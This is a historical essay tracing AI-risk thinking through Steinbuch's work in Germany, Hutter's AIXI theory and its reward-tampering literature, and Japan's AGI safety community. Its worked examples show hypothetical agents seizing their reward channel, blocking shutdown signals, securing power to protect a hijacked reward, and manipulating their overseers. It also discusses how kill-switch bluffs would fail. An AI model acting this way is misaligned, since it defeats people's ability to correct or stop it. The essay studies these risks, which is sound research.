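Computers of the time could do only what they were programmed to do, and nobody knew how to write a program for tasks such as translation. According to Aumann's *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie* (2007), Steinbuch wanted machines that would work out the steps for such tasks themselves. His first attempt was the Lernmatrix ("learning matrix"), an electrical circuit modelled on Pavlov's conditioned reflex.

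The circuit can be pictured as a grid of wires, with a column for each feature of a pattern and a row for each meaning. During training, signals for the features and the correct meaning arrive together and strengthen the connections where their wires cross. Afterwards, the circuit receives only the features and selects the row with the strongest total signal. It can also work backwards, from a meaning to its features.

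Suppose the features are the squares of a three-by-three grid. An L fills the left column and the bottom row, and a T fills the top row and the middle column. If someone erases the bottom right square of the L, all four remaining black squares belong to the L but only two belong to the T, so the circuit still identifies the pattern as an L.

In August 1960 Steinbuch described the Lernmatrix circuit to an SEL director as a magic wand for learning. The company saw no product in it and withdrew its support the next year. By about 1970 his institute was simulating learning on ordinary computers instead. The computer pioneer Friedrich Bauer later told Aumann that the circuit was "utter humbug".

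Steinbuch planned learning machines that would do much more than read letters. In a 1959 lecture he described a machine that would use an internal model of the outside world to predict the results of several possible actions, then carry out only the one it predicted would lead to the desired result. In 1962 he wrote that learning machines would improve their programs by mutation and selection, and would develop ways of working that their designers had never thought of. He also combined Lernmatrix circuits into a device that adapted to its surroundings according to a given scale of values. He thought the main obstacle was memory, which limited such machines to very simple models of the world, but he expected this limit to be temporary.

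### Thought as information processing

In *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Human"), a bestseller first published in 1961, Steinbuch argued that mental activity, as far as anyone can observe, consists of the intake, processing, storage and output of information, and that no one has shown it needs an explanation beyond physics. He held that every subjective experience corresponds to some physical state of the body. If so, a system as large and complex as the human nervous system could in principle be built with enough effort.

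He wrote that computers and brains have almost nothing in common in material or structure, and share only the ability to produce results that people call mental.

Aumann considers Steinbuch's argument circular. Steinbuch knew little biology and based the Lernmatrix on his own idea of how the mind works, then used it as evidence that the mind works that way. This is a good objection to the Lernmatrix as a theory of the brain, but it weakens the forecast less, because a machine could outdo people without working as they do. Helmar Frank, Steinbuch's assistant in the early 1960s, said they wanted to replace people in certain mental tasks by the simplest technical means, not to copy organisms closely.

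Steinbuch also rejected the common objection that machines only do what someone has programmed them to do. *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft?*, Heyder's 1968 review of Steinbuch's book *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed"), quotes Steinbuch's reply that programming a machine for skilled work differs only superficially from training an apprentice. Steinbuch argued that people would not have intelligence either if it had to develop without any communication with the outside world.

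By 1971 Steinbuch admitted that machine intelligence had not met the expectations of the 1950s, but he saw no reason to think that research would suddenly hit an insurmountable barrier. In an article that year he wrote that studies of problem-solving by machines helped people prepare for a time when computers would "possibly" be more intelligent than humans. He treated computers in general as a promise. In *Falsch programmiert* he called the computer a catalyst of enlightenment because it allowed the rational study of problems that people had considered irrational.

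It is harder to tell whether Steinbuch's view changed between editions of *Automat und Mensch*. The first edition's subtitle was about human and machine intelligence, while that of the fourth, in 1971, referred to a "cybernetic anthropology". This suggests a growing interest in what computers reveal about people, but Aumann does not compare the editions' forecasts. The clearest change is in Steinbuch's confidence about timing, since he had once offered SEL a magic wand and was now writing about resignation in his field.

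### The wrongly programmed people

Steinbuch's serious fear was about Germans rather than machines. Heyder quotes his view that the country's problem was "wrongly programmed intelligence". Steinbuch blamed a philosophical tradition detached from the real world, which separated thought from action and morality from behaviour. Under the Nazis, he wrote, harmless family men had signed deportation orders as correctly as they had once signed delivery notes for children's milk.

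These officials resemble the literal-minded machines that Wiener warned about. Steinbuch could have made that comparison, but the passages that Heyder and Aumann quote do not include it. His remedy was better education and a "cybernetic state" in which people would set the standards and steer. The state would run as efficiently as possible but serve only goals that people had consciously chosen.

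This doesn't explain how people would stay in control. Lem had discussed that problem four years earlier in *Summa Technologiae*, where human advisers could veto a regulator's plans and still fail to control it. Steinbuch's later public campaigns also addressed other issues. According to RZ-Mitteilungen, he worried increasingly about education and about a society with too much information.

RZ-Mitteilungen credits Steinbuch and Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on rockets at Peenemünde during the war, with coining *Informatik*, now the German word for computer science, in the 1950s. But it attributes no opinion on superior machines to Gröttrup, and Aumann's study of Steinbuch does not mention him. Sharing credit for the word is not evidence that Gröttrup shared Steinbuch's forecast, so he can't count as a second German engineer who predicted machine superiority, let alone one who warned about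 it.

### Masters and slaves

The wider argument about automation had begun before Steinbuch's book. *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* (Hessler, 2015) traces it through newspapers, trade union publications and the journal of the Association of German Engineers. In the early and mid-1950s, some contributors to the journal wrote casually that machines could replace people, even in mental work. One described the ideal factory as a plant that starts at the push of a button and runs without human help until someone pushes another button.

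The "electronic brain" made this prospect more disturbing than earlier machinery had, because people had long regarded their intellect as what set them apart from machines. Engineers soon changed their message and promised that automation would turn the worker from the machine's servant into its master. This promise recalls Hermann Schmidt's wartime hope of freeing people from tending machines. Siegfried Balke, the federal minister for nuclear affairs, wrote in 1957 that people's mechanical creations would not dethrone them.

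Hessler explains the promise partly by the memory of the war. After industrialised killing and the atomic bomb, technology seemed to have escaped human control, and engineers complained that they were being blamed. Talk of mastery helped them defend their profession. They could not have had much experience to base it on, since few West German factories had automated by then.

The idea of people serving machines was older than computers. Marx had described the factory worker as an appendage of the machine. In 1875 the German engineer Franz Reuleaux wrote that machines had become so self-acting that they could sometimes pass for rational, while the people who served them sank to the level of machines. Germans therefore did not need Butler or Wiener to imagine such servitude. But a worker who has to keep pace with a machine has lost power to the factory's owner, who can still switch the machine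 off. Loss of control in the modern sense would mean that even the owner could not switch it off.

Trade unionists and journalists doubted that workers would enjoy overseeing the machines. Much of the work consisted of waiting for a fault while staying alert enough to deal with it. Some firms reportedly let workers play table tennis or keep fish to pass the time. The critics Hessler quotes treated this as a problem of boredom and strain. It also makes human control weaker, because bored workers are poorly placed to judge when to use Wiener's off switch.

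Both sides knew Wiener, whose popular book had been available in German since 1952. Hessler finds that the unions relied on him more than the engineers did, and that participants in the debate valued him mainly for his prediction of mass unemployment. His argument about machines that follow their instructions too literally seems to have attracted less attention.

Schwarz (2015), in *‚Werkzeuge der Geschichte‘*, finds that Wiener's books were standard references in parallel debates in East and West Germany. East German thinkers expected automation to help overcome capitalism. Kolman, in Moscow, similarly blamed capitalism for automation's dangers. Enthusiasts in both German states wanted to extend feedback control from factories to whole economies and societies.

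### The governing machine and its conscience

The writer who came closest to the modern question was Baranowsky, a contributor to the political journal *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* rather than an engineer defending automation. Baranowsky's 1963 article, *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)*, described "governing machines" that could play through ten thousand versions of a crisis to find the best foreign policy. Dubarle had used the same term in French fifteen years earlier, though for a machine with much wider powers.

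Baranowsky compared the computer to a ship's pilot. Unlike a helmsman, who follows orders, a pilot accepts a task from the captain and has wide discretion about how to do it. People similarly give a computer a problem and let it choose how to solve it, often because they don't know how themselves. Baranowsky therefore asked whether people might lose their mastery over the machine.

His main example was American air defence. By his account, a computer checked radar reports of possible attackers, weighed the military risk, and could put the nuclear defences on alert and notify the president. People still formally decided whether to go to war, but he thought a machine without a conscience now made the real decision. He also quoted Wiener's remark that a slave cannot be both clever and obedient.

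Baranowsky then reassured his readers that machines would remain slaves as long as people kept their sense of good and evil. He argued that machines have no self-awareness and so cannot develop values or true imagination. But a lack of values does not make a machine obedient. Only its instructions would stop such a machine from doing harm, which was the problem with the air defence computer and Omohundro's chess robot. People with a clear sense of good and evil could still give a machine a badly worded task.

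### What separates a forecast from a warning

Steinbuch's 1959 design can illustrate what his forecast left out. Suppose such a machine runs a steelworks, and its scale of values counts only tonnes of steel. The works can make 100 tonnes a day, but staff halt it one day in ten for safety checks, so it averages 90. If the machine blocked the halt signal, the average would rise to 100.

A machine whose internal model covers only the furnaces will never find this option, even if it runs them better than any person could. If the model also covers the staff and the signal, and the machine can block the signal, it will do so.

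People therefore lose control of a superior machine only if it also has a goal that conflicts with being stopped, a model that includes the people who might stop it, and some means of preventing them. Steinbuch expected memory to grow, which would make the second condition more likely, because more memory allows a fuller model of the world. People choose the scale of values and can change it, as he might have replied, but a machine that predicts the change will lead to less steel has the same reason to prevent it as to block the halt signal.

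The forecast is best graded as Steinbuch's own elaboration of a common source. He worked within cybernetics and knew of related American research. *Zeichenerkennung*, the chapter on character recognition in *Automat und Mensch* (Steinbuch, 1961), cites English-language work on pattern recognition and learning, which rules out "no contact". These citations don't establish that he took the forecast from Turing or from Warren McCulloch, the American neurophysiologist who had modelled nerve cells as logical circuits, but he could easily have known their work, since German-speaking specialists were citing both men by the early 1960s. He added a learning circuit of his own and an argument that limited memory was only a temporary obstacle.

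His known statements contain no warning about loss of control, so there is nothing to grade. Baranowsky's warning is an import with adaptation, because he took its core from Wiener, added the comparison with a pilot and drew a more comforting conclusion than Wiener did.

Steinbuch appears to have left no trace in later English-language writing on AI risk. Some of his books came out in Russian and Japanese, but even specialists in his own field forgot him. Aumann found that when research on neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, German researchers took their ideas from the United States and did not refer to the Lernmatrix. The electrical engineer Wolfgang Hilberg complained that his colleagues now read only the English-language literature. Aumann also gives a simpler reason, which is that universities did not teach the Lernmatrix and the computer industry did not use it.

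## How did a theory built in Switzerland become part of alignment research?

In 2000 Marcus Hutter, a German who had trained as a physicist, published a theory in English that aimed to define the most intelligent agent possible. Unlike the work of Steinbuch, also a German, the theory was under discussion among people worried about AI within about two years. The first paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, carries a private address in Munich. By that December Hutter had joined the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA), near Lugano in Italian-speaking Switzerland, and the institute issued a second account, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000).

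Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped direct IDSIA, was already known for neural networks that could retain information over long sequences. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation. None of the three was Swiss, so Switzerland supplied an institute and funding rather than a national tradition of thought.

### A measure found three times

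Hutter's theory needs a measure of how simple an explanation is. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data as the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer produce it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A list of a million coin toss results almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself.

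Three people found this measure separately. Ray Solomonoff, an American who wanted a general method of prediction, published it in 1964. Andrei Kolmogorov, the Soviet mathematician who had defended thinking machines, wanted to define how much information a single object contains, and published it in 1965. Gregory Chaitin, a student in New York who wanted to define randomness, published it in 1966. Kolmogorov later wrote that he had reached the idea before learning of Solomonoff's work, and acknowledged that Solomonoff had been first.

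Independent discovery is rarely this well documented. But all three men started from the universal machine that Turing described in 1936, so they were also elaborating on a common source. Once people have a precise idea of a program, it is fairly natural to ask how short a program can be.

### How AIXI chooses

Solomonoff used the measure for prediction. Every program that reproduces the data so far stays in consideration, but a program of l bits gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves its influence. Hutter extended this from predicting to acting. In each cycle the agent, called AIXI, takes an action a, and its environment returns an observation o and a reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action in cycle k, which in slightly shortened notation is:

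aₖ = arg maxₐₖ Σₒₖᵣₖ … maxₐₘ Σₒₘᵣₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σₚ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program p is a possible world that turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards, and l(p) is its length. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that match everything the agent has seen and would lead to a particular future. The brackets contain the total reward from now until the final cycle, m. The alternating "max" and Σ signs represent planning. At each future step, the agent averages over what might happen and assumes it will then take the best action available, much as a chess player thinks through moves and replies.

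Nobody can run AIXI, because no computer can check every program. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's 2003 account, includes a limited version that tries all programs up to a chosen length. Among those proven never to overestimate their reward, it follows the one with the highest estimate. With programs of up to 100 bits, each decision would still take about 10³⁰ times as long as running one of them. A much rougher approximation learned to play Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

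In the first paper, Hutter wrote that AI systems should be useful to humans, and that people usually know neither the right goal nor the environment in advance. AIXI handles the unknown goal by leaving it to whoever or whatever outside the agent gives the reward.

### Two worlds and a reward channel

Suppose only two programs fit what the agent has seen, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Honest work earns a reward of 0.5 under either program. Seizing the channel that delivers the reward earns 1 under the 3-bit program and 0 under the 5-bit program, for an average of 0.8, so the agent seizes it. Its designers may have meant the reward as a sign of good work, but the formula counts only the number the agent receives.

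If the two lengths were swapped, seizing the channel would be worth only 0.2, and an agent with one cycle left would work instead. With ten cycles left, it would try to seize the channel. If the attempt succeeded, the agent would earn 10. If it failed, the agent would lose one cycle and earn 4.5 from honest work in the other nine. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, compared with 5 for working throughout. Planning ahead can therefore make cheating worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed. But if people would shut the agent down after a failed attempt, the attempt would be worth only 2, less than working.

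The example also depends on which world has the shorter program, which varies with the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, where it adds at most a fixed number of errors, but it can matter enormously for an agent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and his student Jan Leike showed that a badly chosen language can make AIXI stick to almost any behaviour, by assigning a very high starting probability to worlds where anything else leads to zero reward forever. They also showed that one of Hutter's proofs of AIXI's optimality had little content, since every possible agent meets the same standard.

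### Measuring intelligence by reward

Legg and Hutter turned the theory into a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σₑ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵉ⁾ V(π, e)

where e is an environment, K(e) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, e) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. Simple environments dominate. Considering only two environments, of 3 and 5 bits, an agent that earns 1 in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores 0.125. An agent that earns 0.7 in both scores about 0.109.

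*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the preference for simple ones. More important for safety, the measure counts an agent's reward regardless of how the agent gets it. An agent that seizes its reward channel can score as highly as one that does the intended task. Intelligence in this sense is compatible with almost any goal, as Bostrom later argued without formal mathematics.

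### Found in the mathematics or brought to it?

Hutter ends his first paper by discussing the "big questions" about AI. He asks whether physics is computable, whether evolution has stored knowledge in human genes that no simple algorithm could match, and whether consciousness matters, but not whether AI could be dangerous.

In April 2002 Hutter invited a mailing list to discuss AIXI. *Re: decision theory papers* (2002), a reply sent the next day, identified the problem with the reward. The agent will exploit weaknesses in the part of the environment that judges it, unless that part is as intelligent as the agent. It will then collect reward without achieving anything, as drug addicts do. The writer wanted agents to have goals about the world itself, including things they would never observe, but thought hardly any theory existed for this.

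By 2003 Hutter was writing that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers to get more reward, a problem he thought any successful AI would cause. In a 2005 book he also considered whether AIXI would hack its reward directly. He thought it would probably resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. The mailing-list critic also compared the agent to a drug user, but the comparison is too obvious to prove that one took it from the other.

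Legg came to the subject by a different route. Before moving to Lugano, he had worked in New York for a company founded by the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In 2003 he debated AIXI online with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit that studied the safety of superintelligence. Yudkowsky used AIXI to test other people's safety plans because it was defined by an equation, so no one could simply promise that it would behave well, as a developer can with a vague design. He also warned that a purely selfish AI might behave well while its programmers could punish it, then stop once it was strong enough.

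*Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's 2008 thesis from Lugano, proves results about how well universal agents learn and what computable agents can't do. In the last chapter, Legg discusses the dangers of such machines, quoting Good on the intelligence explosion, citing warnings by Bostrom and others, and calling the Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI. Legg links these dangers to the theory mainly through the definition of intelligence, since a machine that can achieve a vast range of goals in many environments would have something close to absolute power. Legg concludes that safety research should begin long before such machines seem likely.

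By the grades used earlier, Legg's general warning is mostly a plain import from English-language authors. The narrower worry about reward came from people who worked out what AIXI would do. The earliest clear statement of it in this report is by an outsider on an English-language mailing list. Hutter may have seen the problem independently, but the statement was a reply to his own invitation, so he had probably read it.

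Accounts differ on how far Hutter shared the American concern. Yudkowsky wrote that after talking to people at the Singularity Institute, Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its reward button. Hutter denied ever saying this and said that these questions were mainly open. In the 2012 survey, he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society. He expected it to improve itself and manipulate its teacher, and asked whether it would be friendly or a psychopath. But he thought it would probably not hack its reward, because that would end in its death.

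But an agent that foresees its death can prepare for it. Suppose a robot that hijacks its reward channel receives a reward of 1 per cycle, but its battery runs out after three cycles. Over ten cycles, hijacking yields a total of 3, while doing its assigned task yields 5. If the robot first spends two cycles without reward securing a power supply, it can then hijack the channel for the remaining eight and collect 8. Hutter's reason for optimism therefore holds only if the robot has no way to protect itself.

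### From the delusion box to reward tampering

In 2011 Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau in Paris made the problem more formal by imagining a "delusion box", which lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. The American computer scientist Bill Hibbard explains their reasoning in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). An agent that learns from reward can get a constant reward of 1 by using the box, but averages less than 1 without it. Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking reward, a set goal or correct predictions would all use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from signals it controls.

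Hibbard pointed out that these arguments are not complete proofs. As a remedy, he proposed basing an agent's goals on its model of the world rather than its raw observations, which is close to the request in the 2002 reply.

Hutter moved to the Australian National University in 2006, and his group there continued this work. His student Tom Everitt wrote a thesis on safe general AI. In 2017, Everitt, Hutter, Orseau, Legg and Victoria Krakovna showed that without further assumptions, no agent can reliably cope with a corrupted reward channel, because it can't tell a deserved high reward from a false one.

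*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Leike wrote with Everitt, Legg and others, separates two problems. In reward gaming, a form of goal misspecification, the agent exploits a mistake in how people defined the reward. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, which can happen even when people have defined the reward perfectly. A cleaning robot that earns points for each gram of dust it collects could game the reward by emptying its bag on the floor and collecting the dust again, or tamper with the reward by altering the scale that weighs the dust.

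Everitt and Hutter proposed a partial solution in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent judges every future by its current reward function, so a plan to rewrite that function so that it gives more reward for no extra work scores badly. But the same rule gives the agent a reason to stop people from correcting the function, so the designers must also make it ignore how its actions affect later corrections. *REALab* (2020), from researchers at DeepMind, moved the problem into a simulated world where the feedback consists of blocks that an agent can push around.

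The most pessimistic version is *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 article by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's data fit equally well with the reward being the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the paper determines the reward, the agent has a reason to keep it there and use any available resources to stop people from removing it, since more protection always makes future reward slightly more certain.

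The argument assumes that the agent loses little by running the test, that it has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended, and that it could defeat people who tried to stop it. The last assumption is the hardest to assess, and if it is false, the agent might cause trouble but not a catastrophe. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Hutter and a colleague, had already described an agent designed to avoid the problem. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends when the door opens. It therefore gains nothing from influencing the outside world, provided that the room really is sealed and the agent learns the right model of it.

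### An agent outside its world

A different criticism casts doubt on AIXI as a model of any real machine. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* compares its design to Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI sends out actions and receives observations and rewards, and nothing else crosses the boundary. It considers only computable programs but is not computable itself, so none of those programs can contain AIXI. An AIXI robot might drop an anvil on its own head because it does not model its thinking as depending on anything inside its head. Researchers call the task of describing agents that are part of their world "embedded agency".

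Letting the agent alter its own code doesn't solve this. A reader pointed out in the discussion of *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* that an agent that starts without a good model of self-modification would probably replace itself with something useless.

The criticism weakens both the theory and the case for danger. A robot whose model of the world omits its dependence on a battery has no reason to protect the battery. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter treated death as the point after which AIXI receives nothing, which counts as zero reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, AIXI tries to stay alive. If they run from −1 to 0, it tries to die, even though shifting the range doesn't change which tasks score best. Self-preservation therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of reward range. In 2025 Cole Wyeth and Hutter proved that several suspected failures of embedded agency occur in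 a version of AIXI that also predicts its own actions.

Real AI systems can learn about the computers they run on from ordinary text, so they may avoid AIXI's blind spot. But then the argument that they would guard their power supply or reward depends on what they have learned, and AIXI's equation can't settle it.

### From Lugano to the AI companies

After the thesis, Legg moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London. Lecture List advertised a talk by Legg that introduced AIXI and ended with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg gave another talk to about 50 people in London, which ended with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

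In London Legg met Demis Hassabis, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), a paper on turning the intelligence measure into a practical test, lists DeepMind as Legg's affiliation. In an interview that year, Legg named AI as the greatest risk of the century. Asked how likely human extinction was soon after the arrival of human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also doubted that people could prove a machine safe before they knew how it would work.

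Other members of the circle also went to work at DeepMind, including Orseau, Everitt, eventually Hutter, and several of the IDSIA colleagues whom Legg thanks in the thesis. Leike joined after finishing a doctorate with Hutter, and in 2017 he and Legg helped write an influential paper on learning from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better behaviour, and the system learned a reward function from their choices. AI companies later used the same approach to train chatbots. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

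These careers show how the worry about reward reached the companies, but not that AIXI shaped the methods, because learning from human choices doesn't use its equation. Leike's co-authors on the 2017 paper included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had come to AI safety by other routes.

### Why Schmidhuber disagrees

Schmidhuber knew the theory as well as anyone and served on Legg's thesis committee. In 2003 he described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help it reach its goal. On a mailing list the next year, someone complained that the machine's goal could be badly defined, a problem it had inherited from AIXI. In *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky agreed that this was the entire problem of making AI friendly, but he thought it hardly fair to blame Schmidhuber unless Schmidhuber planned to build the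 machine.

Schmidhuber expects machines to surpass people. In interviews he has said that most AI research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier, because that is what customers pay for. He has also said that nuclear weapons worry him more than AI does. He expects superintelligent machines to be interested mainly in one another and to move into space, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. He thinks curious machines would be fascinated by life and want to protect it, at least until they understood it.

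The argument about space is right about where most of the resources are, but the Earth is still the nearest source of material for a machine built here, and nearly any goal gives the machine a reason to acquire more. The argument from curiosity is better, since Ring and Orseau found that a knowledge-seeking agent has less reason than others to deceive itself. But in Schmidhuber's own theory, a curious agent earns reward for getting better at predicting what it observes, so the reward for studying people would stop once it could predict them well. Curiosity also doesn't rule out harmful experiments, such as the one Dneprov's Suema planned for her maker.

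## Is Japan's AGI safety community home-grown?

Japanese fiction writers were describing computers that rule people by the late 1950s. But it was only in the 2010s that researchers in Japan began to organise around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. They took their account of the danger mostly from English-language authors and seem to have drawn little on the earlier fiction, but they developed more of their response themselves.

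### Computers that rule cities

In Kōbō Abe's novel *Inter Ice Age 4*, serialised in 1958 and 1959, a scientist builds a machine that predicts the future and can model individual people, including him. The model of him predicts that he will oppose the future the machine has forecast. It threatens him over the telephone in his own voice and takes part in the decision to have him killed.

Osamu Tezuka's comic *Phoenix: Future* (1967–68) is set in the year 3404, when the last people live in five underground cities and obey computers. Two of the computers disagree about a fugitive. Each trusts its own calculation, so they go to war, and all five cities are destroyed. In Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970), computers linked by telephone collect people's secrets and use them to steer everyone towards a quiet, orderly life.

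Abe's story has part of the mechanism in modern AI risk arguments, because the model acts against a man who would interfere with the forecast. In Tezuka's, people lose control only because they have handed over their decisions. None of the three authors can safely be classed as having had no contact with earlier foreign work. Čapek's robot play had been available in Japanese since 1923, and Wiener's popular book, with its long passage on Dubarle's governing machine, since 1954. The novel *Colossus* appeared in 1966, but its American military computer joins forces with a Soviet one instead of fighting it. The safest grade for all three is "own elaboration of a common source".

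### A machine on the brain's plan

In December 2013 Hiroshi Yamakawa and two colleagues started a seminar on "whole brain architecture", and in August 2015 they turned it into a non-profit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence recognised a special interest group on AGI the next month. Ben Goertzel, the American who had once employed Shane Legg, spoke at its opening symposium, so the group had foreign contacts from the start.

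The Initiative wants to build AGI from machine-learning modules that each do roughly the job of one part of the brain, connected in a way guided by the brain's wiring. In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yamakawa explained why he expected people to coexist more easily with such a machine. Engineers could still analyze it by function, which is hard to do with abilities that emerge from learning. It would also be more likely to behave and value things as people do, so people could communicate with it even after it had surpassed them. In a call for participants in the 1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop, he went further and wrote that brain-like systems have "intrinsic high interpretability and human compatibility".

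Neither benefit follows from the wiring alone. An engineer may know that a module does the work of the hippocampus, which helps form memories, without knowing what it has stored or what the machine plans to do. Koichi Takahashi, who also belongs to the Initiative, wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet tested whether engineers can build human-level intelligence from nearly separate modules, or whether the brain's own wiring is divided that way.

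The claim about values is weaker still. Murderers and tyrants have the same basic brain structure as everyone else. People's values also depend on their bodies and upbringing, which engineers would have to supply separately. A faithful copy might also inherit a fear of death and a liking for power. A machine with a brain's layout may well be easier to study than an equally capable one with no recognisable parts, but that is a much smaller claim.

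By 2024 Yamakawa himself had given brain-like AGI a smaller role, as a possible intermediary between people and a superintelligence of some other design. The intermediary would have to understand the superintelligence, and resembling a human brain would not help it do that.

### Takahashi's four futures

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) sorts the distant future into four scenarios. Takahashi first presented the paper to the Japanese society in June 2018 and later published it in English.

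| Scenario | What holds the machines back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | They never learn to act without instructions | People stay in charge |
| Ecosystem | No single machine can improve enough to dominate | Many AIs depend on one another, and nobody can switch them all off |
| Multipolar | Treaties or rivalry | No machine dominates for now, but one still could |
| Singleton | Nothing sufficient | One machine gains lasting dominance |

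Takahashi took "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage" from the English edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defined the second term more strictly, as having an effective answer to every move an opponent could make. He then asked what physics and computer science would allow, and this part contains most of the paper's new material.

One of Takahashi's limits is that a machine must predict what its rivals will do in order to dominate them, and for many problems the computing this takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computing, a machine with a thousand times its rivals' computing power can look only three steps further ahead than they can. He allowed for an exception, in which a machine gains a brief lead by luck and makes it permanent before the others catch up.

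His other limits seem less restrictive. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so a machine spread across the planet would need at least that long to react as one unit, while human governments take days. He estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, and that the physical minimum for a conventional computer is roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules per calculation. By those figures, 10 watts could in principle support the calculations of a thousand brains.

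The ecosystem scenario is the most useful part of the paper because it separates loss of control from domination by one machine. People could not shut down such a network because, as with the power grid, too much would depend on it. Butler described this kind of dependence in 1863. Overall, the paper adapts imported ideas.

### Two circles meet in 2023

In January 2023 Blaine Rogers, a machine-learning engineer, founded AI Safety Tokyo, which held 47 weekly study meetings in its first year, each with about seven people. Rogers wrote that, as far as he knew, he was the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety when he started it. By then Takahashi's paper was nearly five years old, and Yamakawa had told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that it was not too early to act on safety. Rogers's remark suggests that the English-speaking and Japanese-speaking circles knew little of each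 other.

That March the London company Conjecture and the Tokyo company Araya held the Japan Alignment Conference. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit, followed later that year, with Takahashi as chair and Yamakawa as a director. In his talk *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) counted about 100 active members and listed an American, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, as an external adviser. The other speakers at the meeting, held in Yokohama, included Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, according to OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024).

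Japanese readers could also read the main arguments about AI risk in translation. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Japanese in 2017, and Russell's *Human Compatible* followed in 2021. The Future of Life Institute published a Japanese version of the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 aims for AI research from a 2017 conference in California.

The Japanese society's own ethical guidelines include a less familiar principle, the ninth, which says that AI itself should follow the same ethical rules as AI researchers.

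### Living with what people cannot control

In 2017 Yamakawa expected a society of augmented humans and public AIs. He thought nobody would be able to fully understand this society, but people could still set its basic direction. He was more worried about what people would do with powerful technology. He compared the past to a large field where everyone carries a bamboo spear, and the future to a small room where everyone has a bomb.

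In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa (2024) assumes instead that people will be unable to control superintelligence as they wish. He calls the study of how they might survive anyway "post-singularity symbiosis". He expects superintelligence to arrive because progress is fast and hard to stop. He also expects any superintelligence that lasts to protect its own information and hardware, a premise he credits to Omohundro and Bostrom. He argues that people should accept both points and look for ways to adapt while keeping as many of their present values as possible. The self-preservation premise is a plain import, while the research programme built on it is an import with adaptation.

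Part of the programme concerns what value humans might have to a superintelligence. The AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises a later event where Yamakawa answered that AIs could learn from the robustness that biological societies have built up over long periods. But an AI would no longer need those societies once it had learned this. Another part covers threats, such as switches that set off an electromagnetic pulse, or bluffs about hidden kill switches. Yamakawa concedes that such measures could destroy trust. The bluff would also fail against a superintelligence that had read his post.

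Human survival isn't always clearly the goal. In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa said that, in his very personal view, the survival of intelligence might one day matter more than the survival of the human race. *Life revolution scenario*, by Yamakawa and Matsuo, proposes handing technological rule to a society of digital life forms so that life can continue indefinitely. Someone could support coexistence as a way to save people and still reject that plan.

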